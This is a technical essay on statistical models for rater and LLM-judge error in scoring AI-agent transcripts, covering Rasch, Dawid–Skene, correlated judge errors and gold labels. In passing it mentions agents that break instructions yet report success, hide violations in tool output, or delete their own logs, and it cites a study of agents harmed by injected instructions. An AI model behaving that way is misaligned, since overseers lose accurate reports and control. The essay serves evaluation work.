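| 2 | 0 / 12 / 88 | 1 / 27 / 72 | 8 / 31 / 61 | 0 / 38 / 62 | 0 / 10 / 90 |

The last rater sometimes believes an agent that breaks an instruction and then reports success, and so gives the top score to 30% of the worst transcripts.

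The Rasch model excludes these three raters. Moving from quality −3 to quality 0 multiplies the odds of a 1 against a 0 by e³, or about 20, for every Rasch rater, but by only 2.7 for the erratic rater.

Second, the squared chance of a 1 divided by the product of the chances of a 0 and a 2 should be the same for every rater and every class. Quality and severity cancel in this ratio, leaving e^(t₂ − t₁), which is about 7.4 here. The rater who avoids the ends has a ratio of about 148 in every row, so separate thresholds would fit that rater. The rater who trusts the closing message has a ratio of 64 for class 1 and 0.01 for class 0, so no set of thresholds can fit both rows.

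These ratios hold only roughly in real data, because transcripts in the same class differ in quality and each row of a confusion matrix averages over them.

### Signal detection: how sharply a rater sees and where they draw the line

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Their impression varies between occasions, and they answer "yes" when it passes a cut-off. *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2010) applies this idea to raters of test answers.

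As in Dawid–Skene, each transcript has a hidden true class k. It gives rater r an impression centred on D_r × k, plus random noise. The rater has ordered cut-offs c_r1, c_r2 and so on, and reports the category in which the impression falls:

P(label below l | true class k) = F(c_rl − D_r k), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

D_r measures how well the rater tells the classes apart, and the cut-offs describe how the rater uses the scale. Suppose D_r is 4 and the cut-offs are 2 and 6, midway between the classes. The rater then gives a class 1 transcript a 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 12%, 76% and 12%. If D_r is 2 and the cut-offs are 1 and 3, again midway between the classes, the probabilities become 27%, 46% and 27%. Raising both cut-offs makes the rater more severe, and moving them apart makes the rater favour the middle category.

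The model needs K parameters per rater, so on a seven-point scale it uses seven where Dawid–Skene uses 42. With a yes/no label both models use two, and they can produce the same error rates. So when each transcript has only two yes/no labels, the data don't determine the prevalence under either model.

The equation assumes that neighbouring classes are equally far apart in the rater's perception. But a rater may easily see that an agent broke an instruction and struggle to tell partial from full compliance. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) allows the distances to differ, which takes 2(K − 1) parameters per rater. Zhou, in *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, tested the equal-distance model on simulated data. Parameter recovery was very good when every rater scored everything and reasonably good when each scored only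 part. On real essay scores, the equal-distance model did better than the more flexible one.

Neither version can reproduce the rater who trusts the closing message. If the rater gives a 1 to only 5% of class 0 transcripts, the two cut-offs must be so close together that the rater can give a 1 to at most 6% of class 1 transcripts, compared with 80% in the table.

### GLAD: some transcripts are harder than others

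Dawid–Skene and the signal detection model both treat all transcripts in a class as equally easy. The GLAD model of Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each item a difficulty. For a yes/no label,

P(rater r labels transcript i correctly) = F(α_r β_i)

Here α_r is the rater's ability and β_i, which is always positive, is how easy the transcript is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time when β_i is 2 and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. For a rater with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 73% and 53%. As transcripts get harder, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%.

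GLAD can't represent severity, because it gives a rater the same chance of missing a violation as of raising a false alarm on an equally easy transcript. It also can't describe a transcript that misleads good raters. If an agent hides a violation in a long tool output and 80% of competent raters miss it, their chance of being right is 20%, but GLAD never puts that chance below 50% for a rater with positive ability. It also estimates a separate difficulty for each transcript, so with two or three labels on each, those estimates depend heavily on the prior.

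A Rasch model explains disagreement on difficult cases by rater severity. When a transcript is near a threshold, lenient raters will usually pass it and severe raters will usually fail it. If the same raters are always on the lenient side, the disagreement comes from their standards, but if the raters on that side change at random from one transcript to the next, GLAD's explanation is more plausible.

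### Ten ratings of one transcript are not ten transcripts

Suppose ten raters score a transcript on four criteria, and we want to estimate its general quality. The transcript contains a factual error, so all ten give it a low score for accuracy. We can then be almost certain that its accuracy is poor, but we have learned little more about its general quality than we would have from one careful rater. The basic many-facet Rasch model, however, treats the ten low scores as ten independent pieces of evidence about general quality.

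Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, explain the fault by comparison with a simpler model for continuous scores. Let v_c be the variance between criteria for the same transcript and v_r the variance between raters on the same criterion. With C criteria and R raters, the error variance of the average score is

v_c / C + v_r / (CR)

Treating all the scores as independent gives (v_c + v_r) / (CR) instead. If both variances are 1, the correct standard error for ten raters and four criteria is 0.52, but assuming independence gives 0.22. With four criteria, adding raters cannot reduce the correct standard error below 0.5, whereas the one that assumes independence falls towards zero.

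The same thing happens when we estimate a system's quality from a sample of transcripts. Extra raters can't remove the uncertainty from sampling only 100 transcripts. The fault doesn't arise if we want to know only how good one transcript is on one criterion, because each repeated rating is then further evidence of that transcript's quality on that criterion.

Patz and colleagues correct it by splitting the process into two stages. Each transcript first gets an *ideal category* on each criterion, which is the score that an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give. The ideal category x follows a Rasch equation without raters:

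ln [P(x = k) / P(x = k − 1)] = q_i − d_c − t_ck

Each rater then reports the ideal category with some error. The probability that rater r reports l when the ideal category is k is proportional to

exp [−(l − k − b_r)² / (2w_r²)]

The bias b_r shifts the rater's scores up or down, and the variability w_r spreads them out. A severe rater has a negative bias, which is the opposite of the sign convention in a Rasch model. When the bias is between −0.5 and 0.5, the rater's most likely score is the ideal one.

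This is a confusion matrix with only two parameters per rater, however many categories there are. It can describe severe and erratic raters, but not those who avoid the ends of the scale. To describe those raters, Patz and colleagues suggest letting the bias depend on the ideal category, so that it is positive below the middle of the scale and negative above it. DeCarlo instead uses the signal detection model for the second stage, which gives each rater K parameters.

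### What the hierarchical model found in Florida

Patz and colleagues fitted their model to 557 pupils' answers to 11 mathematics questions from a Florida test, scored by 38 raters. In one subset, where seven raters scored three questions, the evidence that the raters differed in bias was weak, but Rater 16 was clearly more variable than the rest. When the ideal score was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the fitted values imply that Rater 16 gave a 2 only 52% of the time, compared with 87% for Rater 13. A basic Rasch model would have estimated the small differences in severity but treated these two raters as equally consistent.

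The ideal category is a consensus inferred from the ratings, so a rater's apparent reliability depends on who else scored the same work. Rater 36 had a variability of 0.05 in the three-question data, which indicates almost perfect reliability. When Patz and colleagues added four more ratings of every answer, the rater's estimated variability rose to 0.37.

Repeated ratings also added little precision in the Florida data. Patz and colleagues give 95% intervals for five pupils' proficiency. The intervals narrowed by about 30% on average when the number of questions rose from three to 11, but didn't narrow on average when the number of ratings per answer rose from two to six. One pupil's interval widened from 1.26 logits to 1.50 because the additional raters disagreed. An evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of a system's quality should therefore usually use extra labels for new transcripts,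 once there is enough overlap to estimate the raters' errors.

Patz and colleagues report that the hierarchical model fits much better than the basic many-facet model. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, fell from 55,667 to 35,198. They attribute the improvement to modelling the dependence between ratings of the same answer. But the hierarchical model also estimates each rater's variability separately, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that.

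They also simulated 500 examinees, five questions and three raters. The basic model's 95% intervals contained only two of the five true question difficulties, while the hierarchical model's contained all five. For the best examinee, whose true proficiency was 6.03, the basic model's interval ran from 1.98 to 3.78 and the hierarchical model's from 1.89 to 6.12. They generated the data from the hierarchical model, which gave it an advantage. Still, the simulation shows that when the basic model is false in this way, its intervals are too narrow and unreliable raters pull its estimates towards the middle of the scale.

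Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) compared the hierarchical model with a generalised partial credit model, which has no parameters for raters. Rater effects made estimates of proficiency much less accurate, though a second rating reduced this loss of accuracy. The hierarchical model consistently did better than the partial credit model.

In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre thinks that a "truly measurement-based" version of the model has yet to be formulated. One of Linacre's suggestions is to consider every possible ideal category and its probability instead of a single ideal category. The 2002 method in effect already does this, because it draws a new ideal category for every answer at each step of the fitting.

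### Adding consistency and centrality to the Rasch equation

*Generalised many-facet Rasch models* keep the continuous scale of quality but let raters differ in more ways. A simple version is

ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = a_r (q_i − d_c − s_r − t_rk)

The consistency a_r determines how strongly a rater's scores respond to quality. The thresholds t_rk describe *centrality*, a preference for the middle of the scale. The erratic rater in the table has a consistency of 1/3 and ordinary thresholds of −1 and +1. The rater who avoids the ends has a consistency of 1 and thresholds of −2.5 and +2.5. Like the signal detection model, this model has K parameters per rater. It loses specific objectivity because the comparison between two raters now depends on the transcript.

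Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the thresholds without the consistency term. They measured centrality by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds, and Rater 10 stood out with very large values for many of the summarisers. (One passage of their article links centrality to closely spaced thresholds, but wide spacing is what leaves room for the middle categories.)

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest examining Rater 10 more closely, which is sensible, but the rater isn't necessarily at fault. Most of the 15 raters gave 7s very often, especially for accuracy and coherence, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that these raters may have been unable to tell the score levels apart. A careful rater in such a group would look both severe and central.

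These models describe each rater's errors better, but they still overcount repeated ratings. To correct this too, the model needs a term for the effect specific to each combination of transcript and criterion.

### The 2026 dynamic model

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* combines the two approaches. It adds a term for each transcript on each criterion, shared by all raters, that serves as the ideal category. Another term describes how each rater departs from their usual severity on each transcript. The distribution of quality can take any shape, including one with two peaks.

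The dynamic part describes order effects. A rater's severity may depend on the quality of the previous transcript; for example, an excellent transcript may make the next one seem worse. Raters' ability to discriminate can also change over a session, such as through practice or fatigue.

In simulations with 30 people, 30 items and five raters, most of the improvement came from the static terms. When the data contained order effects and quality was normally distributed, the typical error in a person's estimated level was 1.37 with an earlier generalised model, 0.89 with the static terms, and 0.75 with order effects modelled as well. The true levels had a standard deviation of 2.39. When the data had no order effects, modelling them raised the error slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74. Each scenario had only ten simulated datasets, all generated from versions of the new model.

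The real data support the same conclusion. The table shows the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which estimates predictive accuracy, with lower values indicating better models.

| Data | Earlier generalised model | With static terms | With order effects too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people rating ten odours each | 11,166 | 9,660 | 9,646 |
| Five examiners rating 30 dental students | 3,357 | 2,294 | 2,269 |

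The evidence that raters react to the previous item is weak. In the dental data, every examiner's 95% interval for this effect included zero. The dataset also didn't record the order of rating, so the analysis used the order of the rows, which makes the small gain from including order effects hard to interpret.

The evidence for a practice effect is better. Raters' ability to tell odours apart rose from 0.86 times its average for the first odour to about 1.10 times by the eighth or ninth. A few practice transcripts at the start of each session might therefore help human raters. An LLM judge that scores each transcript in a separate call doesn't see the previous one, so the order terms would be unnecessary.

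The static terms can identify a poor rater more precisely than a severity estimate can. One dental examiner distinguished good students from bad ones about half as sharply as the best examiner did, and also varied the most in severity from student to student. The study could estimate these differences with five raters because each scored 30 items per student, but AI transcripts rarely get that many scores.

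### How much data each model needs

The number of parameters per rater gives a first idea of how many labels each model needs.

| Model | Parameters per rater | Three categories | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic many-facet Rasch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hierarchical rater model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Signal detection, equal distances | K | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Generalised many-facet Rasch | K | 3 | 5 | 7 |
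| Signal detection, unequal distances | 2(K − 1) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Dawid–Skene | K(K − 1) | 6 | 20 | 42 |

Rare categories make the difference larger. If a rater labels 200 transcripts and 5% belong to the worst class, Dawid–Skene has about ten labels to estimate that row of the matrix from. The signal detection model also uses the rater's other 190 labels, because the same cut-offs apply to every class. More ratings don't necessarily solve the problem. On one Florida question, 514 of the 557 pupils got a 0 from both raters, so only 43 answers gave any information about the higher scores.

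The hierarchical model has few parameters per rater, but it needs several criteria per transcript or several transcripts per system. With only one criterion and no grouping of transcripts by system, the model can't separate a transcript's general quality from its ideal category. Like the other models, it also needs some overlap between raters.

Before choosing an ordinal model, an evaluator should tabulate the scores that pairs of raters gave to the same transcripts. On a five-category Florida question, two raters disagreed about 128 of the 557 answers, but only 24 of these by more than one category, as an ordinal model would predict. If many transcripts get a 0 from one rater and a 2 from another, someone should read them. If one rater turns out to trust closing messages, that rater needs a free confusion matrix or better instructions, because additional thresholds won't describe the error.

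A basic Rasch model is probably enough if few disagreements run from one end of the scale to the other, the raters' infit values are close to 1, and a model that estimates each rater's consistency separately gives overlapping intervals for all raters. The basic model should also predict held-out labels about as well as the larger models do.

An evaluator who wants to rank systems can check whether the ranking changes with the method used. In one simple simulated dataset from the 2026 study, raw averages and the full dynamic model both had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true order. In a dataset with order effects and two groups of people, the correlation was 0.87 for raw averages and 0.95 for the full model. If raw averages, a basic Rasch model and a generalised one all give the same ranking, the evaluator can report the basic model's results. A claim about the size of the gap between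 two systems still needs standard errors that allow for repeated ratings.

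## Raters who make the same mistakes

Dawid–Skene and the basic Rasch model both rely on conditional independence, which fails whenever raters tend to go wrong on the same transcripts.

Some transcripts are hard for every rater, such as those with a violation buried in a long tool output. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical equivalent, in which several tests miss the same patients because their disease is at an early stage. Raters may also make the same mistakes because they share guidance. If the instructions don't mention agents that delete their own logs, raters who follow the instructions closely will all pass such an agent.

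LLM judges may also share training data and training methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge and finds that both make mistakes in the same places. Literal reading of the rubric, unstated conventions and shared training could each contribute to this overlap, but the study's data aren't enough to separate their effects.

### Two copies and an independent rater

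The extreme case is a rater who copies another. Suppose C1 and C2 are the same LLM judge under two names, with a detection rate of 60% and a clearance rate of 95%. Rater D is better, with rates of 90% and 95%, and errs independently of them. All three read 1,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain a violation. The expected results are:

| C1 and C2 | D | Transcripts | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
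| both "yes" | "yes" | 110 | 108 |
| both "yes" | "no" | 50 | 12 |
| both "no" | "yes" | 110 | 72 |
| both "no" | "no" | 730 | 8 |

The analyst doesn't see the last column, but does see that C1 and C2 never disagree. If two raters err independently, they can avoid ever disagreeing only if each of them always gives the same label within a class. Dawid–Skene therefore takes the copies' label as the true class:

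| | Truth | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 16% |
| Detection and clearance rates of C1 and C2 | 60% and 95% | 100% and 100% |
| Detection and clearance rates of D | 90% and 95% | 69% and 87% |

The model estimates that the copies make no errors and attributes all differences between them and D to errors by D, who is the best of the three raters. It reproduces all the counts exactly, so no test of fit can reveal the problem. More transcripts would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

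*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-rater case, which show how the estimates come from the associations between raters' labels. A strong association between two raters counts as evidence that both are accurate. The article concludes that the formulas are not justified when conditional independence fails.

A fourth rater, E, who is as good as D and independent of everyone, would reveal the problem. D and E would both flag about 67 of the 840 transcripts that the copies pass, while the model would predict about 14. But the solution in which the copies make no errors would still have a higher likelihood than the true error rates, so an analyst who looks only at the estimates would again get the wrong answer.

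Repeated runs of one LLM judge can produce nearly identical judgements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected repeated judgements of 250 items from seven open-weight models. In every setting, repeated judgements of the same item were correlated strongly enough to invalidate a model that treats them as independent.

Weaker dependence does less harm. A simulation study of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that ignoring dependence biases the estimated error rates and makes their intervals unreliable, but that assuming independence is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

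### The same labels with different error rates

Hard transcripts can distort the model's estimates even when raters don't copy each other. Suppose three equally good raters never flag a clean transcript. Of the 200 violations in 1,000 transcripts, 100 are obvious, and each rater catches 95% of them. The other 100 are hidden, and each rater catches 25%. Each rater therefore catches 60% of all violations, and the raters err independently within each group.

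Dawid–Skene again fits the expected counts exactly, but it estimates a prevalence of 12% when the true value is 20%, and a detection rate of 91% when the true value is 60%. All three raters pass 842 transcripts, 42 of which contain a violation. Under the fitted model, the expected number of those 842 transcripts that contain a violation is less than one.

With many more raters, the analyst would see that the transcripts fall into three groups, which raters flag 95%, 25% and 0% of the time. But the analyst still could not tell from the labels whether the middle group consists of hidden violations or of clean transcripts that look suspicious, because both explanations predict the same labels however many raters there are. If they are hidden violations, the prevalence is 20% and the detection rate is 60%. If they are clean, the prevalence is 10%, the detection rate is 95% and raters flag about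 3% of clean transcripts.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this problem is general. If the analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence, the estimated error rates and prevalence can be biased. With few tests, comparing likelihoods may not show which form is right.

Koukounari and colleagues describe two of the competing forms. In one, each case has a normally distributed effect u, which all tests share:

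P(rater r says "yes" | true class k, u) = Φ(β_rk + σ_k u)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ_k determines how strongly the shared effect moves the raters. In the other form, all raters classify a share of cases correctly and err independently on the rest. For example, if all raters catch 40% of violations and each independently catches half of the rest, each rater's detection rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The two forms can imply substantially different error rates, and Koukounari and colleagues report that they are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, which correspond to raters here. Few AI evaluations have more than ten raters per transcript.

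### Standard errors and fit in a Rasch model

A Rasch model fitted to C1, C2 and D would treat the copies' labels as two independent pieces of evidence about each transcript's quality, so the standard errors would be too small. Comparing C1 directly with D would still give the right difference in severity, if the rest of the model holds, because this only requires C1 and D to err independently. Methods that use all three labels at once can give the wrong difference. For example, with pass/fail labels, conditional estimation exaggerates a small difference in severity between D and the copies by about half.

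The fit statistics are also misleading. The copies pull each quality estimate towards their own label, so their residuals are small and rater D's are large. An analyst who removes the rater with the worst infit therefore removes the panel's only independent member. When all the raters share their mistakes to the same degree, no rater's fit stands out, just as when all are equally careless.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* contains a possible example. It fitted the scores of eight human raters and 17 open-weight LLM judges separately, with all of them rating the same 1,600 news summaries. The standardised residuals looked equally normal in both fits. The separation reliability of the summaries was higher for the LLM judges (0.948 against 0.859), though most of that advantage would be expected from a panel twice the size. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only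 .37. The LLM judges agreed well enough to rank the summaries consistently, but their ranking often differed from the human one. The correlation rose to .69 when the study used only the three human experts and the larger LLM judges, so weak raters in both groups account for part of the gap.

The study then removed the effects of quality, severity and criterion difficulty from the ratings. To measure how hard each judgement was, it averaged the absolute residuals across the panel for each summary and criterion. The human and LLM averages correlated at only .15. LLM judges had more trouble than people with consistency (whether the summary agrees with its source) and less with coherence. The correlation is probably somewhat too low, because averages over eight people are noisy. Absolute residuals also don't show whether the judges erred in the same direction. Still, if people and LLM judges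 find different things hard, adding a person to a panel of LLM judges may help more than adding another model.

### How many independent votes LLM judges provide

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlated observations are worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.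 Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Raters' errors can be highly correlated without violating Dawid–Skene's assumption of conditional independence. If raters independently miss 40% of violations and never flag a clean transcript, their errors have a correlation of about .35 at a prevalence of 20%, because all the errors fall in one class. Kohli's finding holds even within each of the three true classes, where the nine judges were worth only 1.9 to 2.4 independent votes.

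The panel was right on 72.0% of items. In a simulation with the same confusion matrices but independent votes, it was right on about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap when Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels, and 13.5% with ten. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the study of summaries suggests that this is a poor measure of difficulty for LLM judges. Shared difficulty could therefore explain much more of the gap. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority vote, with 70.7% of items right.

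More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different providers were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of .56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The main panel of ten judges, made up of five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about .21 and was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The frontier panel was still more accurate. Its majority was right on 93% of pairs, compared with 60% for the open-weight panel, with ties counted as errors.

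The dependence matters for claims about which system is better. In the open-weight panel, treating votes as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of 2.85, which made standard errors about 40% too small. Hossain and colleagues resampled sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether one side was better. In up to 28% of the sets, the difference was significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once.

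High agreement can also hide a class that every judge misses. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three frontier models rated how much harm tool-using agents did after an attacker slipped instructions into their data. The scale ran from 0 to 6, and a deterministic program supplied the reference ratings. Krippendorff's alpha across the three judges was .91 on 188 transcripts. But all three gave a 4 to every transcript with a reference rating of 6, the level for escalating chains of harmful actions. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to the judges' ratings could not detect that level 6 had occurred.

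This evidence comes from only three transcripts, and the judges' similar ratings may reflect a shared reading of their instructions more than a shared failure to recognise escalating harm. The prompt told them to score the single worst outcome, which suggests rating the worst action in a chain rather than the chain as a whole. The chains involved sending data to an outsider and then deleting something. Owiredu-Ashley rates the first action as level 4 and a deletion as level 3, so it isn't obvious that the harm escalated.

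### Modelling the links between judges

One remedy is to add the dependence to the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets. With y_r = 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", the probability of a set of votes on a transcript of class k is proportional to

exp [Σ_r h_rk y_r + Σ_(r<s) w_rsk y_r y_s]

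Here h_rk describes judge r's own tendency to say "yes". The coupling w_rsk is positive if judges r and s tend to say "yes" together, and negative if they tend not to. If all the couplings are zero, the model reduces to Dawid–Skene.

Dawid–Skene can overrule a majority whose raters are less accurate, and a model with couplings can also overrule one whose raters repeat each other's labels. Of the 110 transcripts that both copies pass and D flags, 72 contain a violation, so "violation" is the best answer even though two of the three raters pass them. With the correct error rates, counting the copies as two separate raters gives a 44% probability of a violation, while counting them as one gives the correct 65%.

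In a more extreme example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, the votes are "no", "yes", "yes" and the probability of "yes" is 3.8%. Assuming independence raises it to 96.8%. But two of the three judges are wrong more often than right, so the example is weak evidence about panels of competent judges.

If the couplings between judges are the same for violations and clean transcripts, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If they differ, the level of agreement among judges also helps to tell the two classes apart. Suppose about 35% of judges flag any clean transcript. Most violations are flagged by 90% of judges, but the other 30% of violations are flagged by only 10%. A transcript with very few flags is then a violation, because more judges would flag a clean one. A method that assumes independence would miss those 30% of violations however many judges it used. Balasubramanian and colleagues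 prove a general version of this result.

They also tested the models on three tasks with ten LLM judges and no labelled data for fitting. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings in both classes | Different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 74% | 81% | 80% |

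The gains are large, but the model with different couplings has 111 unknowns for ten judges, compared with 21 for Dawid–Skene. With three judges, it has 13 unknowns and only seven independent proportions to estimate them from, and it takes five judges for the two counts to be equal. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, had the same problem with medical tests, where adding dependence terms left too little information for a unique estimate.

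Even with enough judges, the model must assume that votes depend on each other only in pairs and that the two fitted classes are the true ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not establish when their fitting algorithm finds the right parameters.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested models of the same form on simulated medical data with four or five tests. When the analyst knew which tests depended on each other, these models did much better than models that assume independence. When the analyst didn't know and the dependence was complex, the models often failed to converge. They add that the usual checks, such as plots of residual correlations, don't reliably show which tests depend on each other.

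### Separating quality from what else moves the judges

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden factors affect many judges at once. One is quality, and the others are *confounders*, such as length or style. The method first inverts the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. The entries of the inverse show which judges remain linked after accounting for all the others. The method then splits the inverse into a part with few non-zero entries, which represents direct links between particular judges, and a part that a few shared factors can explain.

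The split works only if most pairs of judges have no direct link. For continuous scores, the factors must also differ in strength, and their patterns of influence across judges must be orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. That rules out a case where the judges who respond most to quality also respond most to length. A second version, for classes and preferences, instead requires three groups of judges that are independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed. This is like the Dawid–Skene requirement of three independent raters, but applied to groups.

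By default, CARE treats the factor with the strongest influence across judges as quality. If all the judges prefer long answers more strongly than good ones, it will report length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this default is doubtful.

In their tests, the version for continuous scores had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, up to 26.8% lower than majority vote's. The version for classes beat both majority vote and Dawid–Skene on all six classification and preference datasets. Dawid–Skene ranged from ten points above majority vote on one dataset to 15 points below it on two others. On one preference dataset, the version for classes was right 70% of the time, while the version for continuous scores was right only 54% of the time, which was worse than majority vote.

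### When only gold transcripts can decide

All these models replace conditional independence with another assumption about how errors are related, and researchers often can't test that assumption using the labels alone. Collecting more labels from the same raters won't show whether the middle group in the earlier example consists of hidden violations, whether the strongest shared factor is quality or length, or whether every rater makes the same error. Answering these questions requires outside information about the true classes.

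A small number of gold labels may be enough. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that knowing the truth for a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to how raters' errors are assumed to depend on each other. In the example with copies, 50 violations with gold labels would show that C1 and C2 catch about 60% of violations, not 100%.

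The gold transcripts must include some on which the raters agreed. Many teams send only disagreements to an expert, which would miss all 42 violations that the three raters passed in the example with hidden violations. A random sample of 100 unanimous passes would contain about five of those violations.

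## Rater bias that changes with the deployment context

The models so far give each rater one severity or one confusion matrix for all transcripts. In the opening example, rater A flagged a quarter of the clean transcripts in coding and the same share in support. Real raters may be stricter about code than about customer service, or worse at spotting failures in code. Testing specialists call it *differential rater functioning* when a rater's severity or error rates differ between kinds of transcript. When this occurs, correcting for a rater's average severity doesn't make scores from two contexts comparable.

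### Two raters in two contexts

Suppose rater A reads only coding transcripts and flags 35% of them, while rater B reads only support transcripts and flags 20%. The design is disconnected, so we can't tell how much of the 15-point gap comes from the raters rather than the transcripts.

Now suppose both raters read the same 300 support transcripts and the same 300 coding transcripts:

| | Support | Coding |
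|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 30 | 45 |
| Only A flags | 30 | 60 |
| Only B flags | 30 | 15 |
| Neither flags | 210 | 180 |
| A's flagging rate | 20% | 35% |
| B's flagging rate | 20% | 20% |

Going by A's labels, the system fails more often in coding. Going by B's, it fails equally often in both contexts.

On the shared transcripts, the gap in severity between raters A and B differs between support and coding. In support, each rater flags 30 transcripts that the other passes, so the pass/fail calculation gives them the same severity. In coding, A flags 60 that B passes and B flags 15 that A passes, so A is more severe by ln 4, or 1.39 logits. The gap therefore changes by 1.39 logits, with a standard error of √(1/30 + 1/30 + 1/60 + 1/15), or 0.39.

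But the table can't show which rater changed, because three explanations fit the same counts. The system may be equally good in both contexts, with A stricter about code. It may be worse at coding, with B too lenient about code. Or it may be better at coding, with both raters stricter there and A much more so.

More raters make some explanations less plausible. If ten raters read both sets and only A's flagging rate rises in coding, A has probably changed. But if all ten rates rise by the same amount, we can't tell whether the raters or the system changed, because either would have the same effect on the ratings.

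A change between contexts in two raters' difference in severity is harder to estimate than the difference itself. Suppose the raters share 100 transcripts in each context and disagree on 30 of them, with each rater harsher on 15. The standard error is 0.26 logits for their average difference in severity and 0.52 logits for the change in that difference between contexts.

### A severity or a matrix for each context

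In a Rasch model, the analyst adds an *interaction term*, b_rx, for the extra severity of rater r in context x:

ln [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = q_i − d_c − s_r − b_rx − t_k

These terms need constraints, because adding 1 to b_rx for every rater in coding and 1 to the quality of every coding transcript changes no probability. The usual constraints make the terms sum to zero across raters in each context and across contexts for each rater. In the example, A gets +0.35 in coding and −0.35 in support, and B gets the reverse. The model splits the change evenly between the raters, so the estimated gap in the system's quality falls midway between the gaps that A's and B's labels imply.

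Making the terms sum to zero in each context assumes that the panel as a whole doesn't become stricter or more lenient. Even if that is true of raters in general, it won't be exactly true of a small panel. Suppose the change in severity from support to coding has a standard deviation of 1 logit across the people a company might hire. The average change in a panel of three then has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58 logits, however many transcripts the raters read. A company that wants to compare contexts may therefore gain more from adding raters than from adding transcripts.

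The matching Dawid–Skene model gives each context its own prevalence and each rater a separate confusion matrix in each context, θ_rx(k, l). This is the same as fitting one model per context. With three raters reading shared transcripts in both contexts, the model has 14 unknowns and the data have 14 independent proportions.

Unlike a Rasch model, a Dawid–Skene model can detect some shifts that all the raters share. Suppose 20% of transcripts contain a violation in both the support and coding contexts, and no rater ever flags a clean one. Each rater catches 90% of violations in support but only 60% in coding, so each flags 18% of support transcripts and 12% of coding transcripts. A Rasch model would attribute the lower rate in coding to better behaviour by the system. But if the raters miss violations independently, any two of them will both flag 7.2% of coding transcripts. Since there are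 no false alarms, the prevalence in coding is 0.12² / 0.072 = 0.20, which matches the true 20%.

If all three raters instead miss the same 40% of coding violations, any two will both flag 12%, and the same calculation gives a prevalence of 12%. The model can therefore detect when all the raters start making more independent mistakes, but not when they all miss the same violations or all change what they count as a violation in the same way.

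Estimating a separate confusion matrix for a rater in each of two equally large contexts halves the number of labels behind each estimate. Partial pooling can also help here. It pulls the rater's error rates in each context towards that rater's average, but this can hide a real difference between the contexts.

### The Hui–Walter design

Two raters are normally too few for Dawid–Skene. But Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two medical tests are enough if doctors apply both to two populations with different disease prevalence, and each test has the same error rates in both populations.

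For AI transcripts, this means that two raters read the same set of transcripts from each of two contexts. The six unknowns are each rater's detection rate and clearance rate, and the prevalence in each context. Their ratings give three independent proportions per context, or six in total.

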